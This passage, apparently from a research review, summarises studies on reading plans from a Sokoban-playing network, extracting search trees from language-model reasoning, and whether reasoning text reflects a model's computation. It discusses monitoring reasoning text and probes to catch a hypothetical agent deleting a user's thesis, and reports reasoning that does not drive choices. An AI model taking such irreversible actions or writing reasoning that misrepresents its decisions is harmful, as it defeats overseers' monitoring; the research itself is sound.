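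Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. In their tests, changing the agent's movement channels produced the intended action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. For box movements, the difference between 86.3% and 82.5% was within the margin of error.

Reading the plan also revealed a difference between what the researchers rewarded and what the network learned. Training penalised every step, but the channels don't record how long a route is. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects the box to the target first. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

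An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), reported that the plan inside the network predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. Probing a network for its plan could therefore warn people before it takes an irreversible action. For example, if a disk-cleaning network represented which files it was going to delete, a probe could flag the thesis before the network deleted it.

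However, Sokoban is an unusually good case. Each part of the network corresponds to a square on the board, so the researchers knew where to look, and the rules suggested what to look for. Even so, they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and one other type of network, but left open whether networks generally learn to plan.

### Search trees in a language model's reasoning

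Many language models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and these often resemble a search, as in "If I play here, the opponent must block there." *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned such passages into trees and tested whether the models acted on them.

Twenty-seven language models played a version of four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. Thirteen provided only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers 9,696 passages of reasoning from the other 14. Another language model, GPT-5, listed every move considered in each passage, along with the replies and counter-replies.

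To check the extraction, a person transcribed 140 passages by hand. GPT-5's trees had an average similarity of 0.956 to the hand-transcribed ones, where 1 means identical. GPT-5 reproduced the whole tree exactly in 75% of cases, and most of the rest differed by a single move. It found 97% of the moves at the first level but 84% at the fourth, so the deepest parts of the trees are the least reliable. A simpler program that collected every coordinate in the text found 18.1 per passage, compared with 6.3 moves under consideration in the hand transcriptions, because many of the coordinates described the board.

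The language models looked ahead 1.8 moves on average, counting both players' moves. An earlier study estimated that people playing the same game looked four to six moves ahead, but it inferred this from the moves they made, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no measurable difference to how often a model won.

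They then asked which parts of the tree best predicted the chosen move. Their formula gives each position a value that mixes how good it looks now with how good it looks after further moves:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × (best value among the next positions).

h(s) scores the pieces on the board, and "best" means best for whoever moves next. Only the position right after the first move counts if γ is 0, and only the ends of the branches count if γ is 1.

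Suppose move A is valued at 5 before the opponent's reply and −3 after it, while move B is valued at 2 before the reply and 1 after it. A is better when γ = 0 (5 against 2), and B is better when γ = 1 (1 against −3). A player who writes down the opponent's reply to A and plays A anyway is behaving as if γ were 0.

For every language model with enough data, the best value of γ was close to 0. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different board-scoring method, γ was 0 for ten of the 13 models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three. The models wrote about deeper positions, but these had little or no influence on their choices.

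Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Every edit removed the final statement of the decision.

| Also removed | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.0–2.1% |
| The largest discussion of a rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |
| All discussion of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The same, except paragraphs about only the first move | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, except paragraphs about only the first move or only the reply | 2.1–3.7% |

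The text clearly affects the choice of move, since removing the discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice. But restoring only the paragraphs about the first move, without any of the deeper analysis, was almost enough to bring back the original choice.

This does not quite prove that the deeper analysis was useless, because the experiment restored paragraphs such as "this move looks strong", which may summarise what the model found by looking ahead. The models also kept their original choice in 39.8% to 68.0% of cases even after all discussion of it was removed, so something besides the text also influences the decision. The study covers only one game and models from 2025 or earlier.

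### Whether reasoning text reflects the computation

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that people should stop treating this text as a record of thinking. Companies usually train the models by rewarding correct answers, without directly rewarding correct reasoning. The text may therefore help a model reach an answer without being a logical argument for it.

Ordinary language is hard to check for validity, so the group experimented with text that a program can check. They trained small models on mazes paired with records of how the A* search algorithm had solved them. At test time, the models wrote similar records before giving a path. Whether a record was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct.

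They then trained models on mazes paired with records from other mazes, and these models did as well as the others or better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed right and wrong records, which suggests that the models benefited from a consistent pattern rather than from what the records meant. Further training that rewarded correct paths improved the paths but not necessarily the records. The length of a record also did not indicate how difficult the maze was. On a grid with no walls, where A* would need very little work, a model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long records and failed.

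These experiments show that reasoning text can help a model even if it is meaningless to a reader. They don't show that the text of a large language model is usually meaningless, because small models trained on swapped records are a very artificial case. They also don't contradict the four-in-a-row experiment, because text can affect a decision without being a sound argument for it. Chen and colleagues themselves warn against treating the text as a transparent record.

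Readable text can also mislead people. In a study that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, people who saw a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers to questions they could not check themselves. The paper recommends checking the answer instead, ideally with a separate program. For a plan, that program would be a validator, which would still accept a harmful plan such as "delete the thesis" if it was formally correct.

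Other researchers have urged companies to keep reasoning text readable so that people can monitor it. The two positions conflict less if people use the text only for warnings. If a model writes that the owner will lose the only copy of her thesis, an administrator has good reason to stop the deletion, whether or not that sentence influenced the model. If the text never mentions the thesis, the administrator still has to check which files the model is about to delete.
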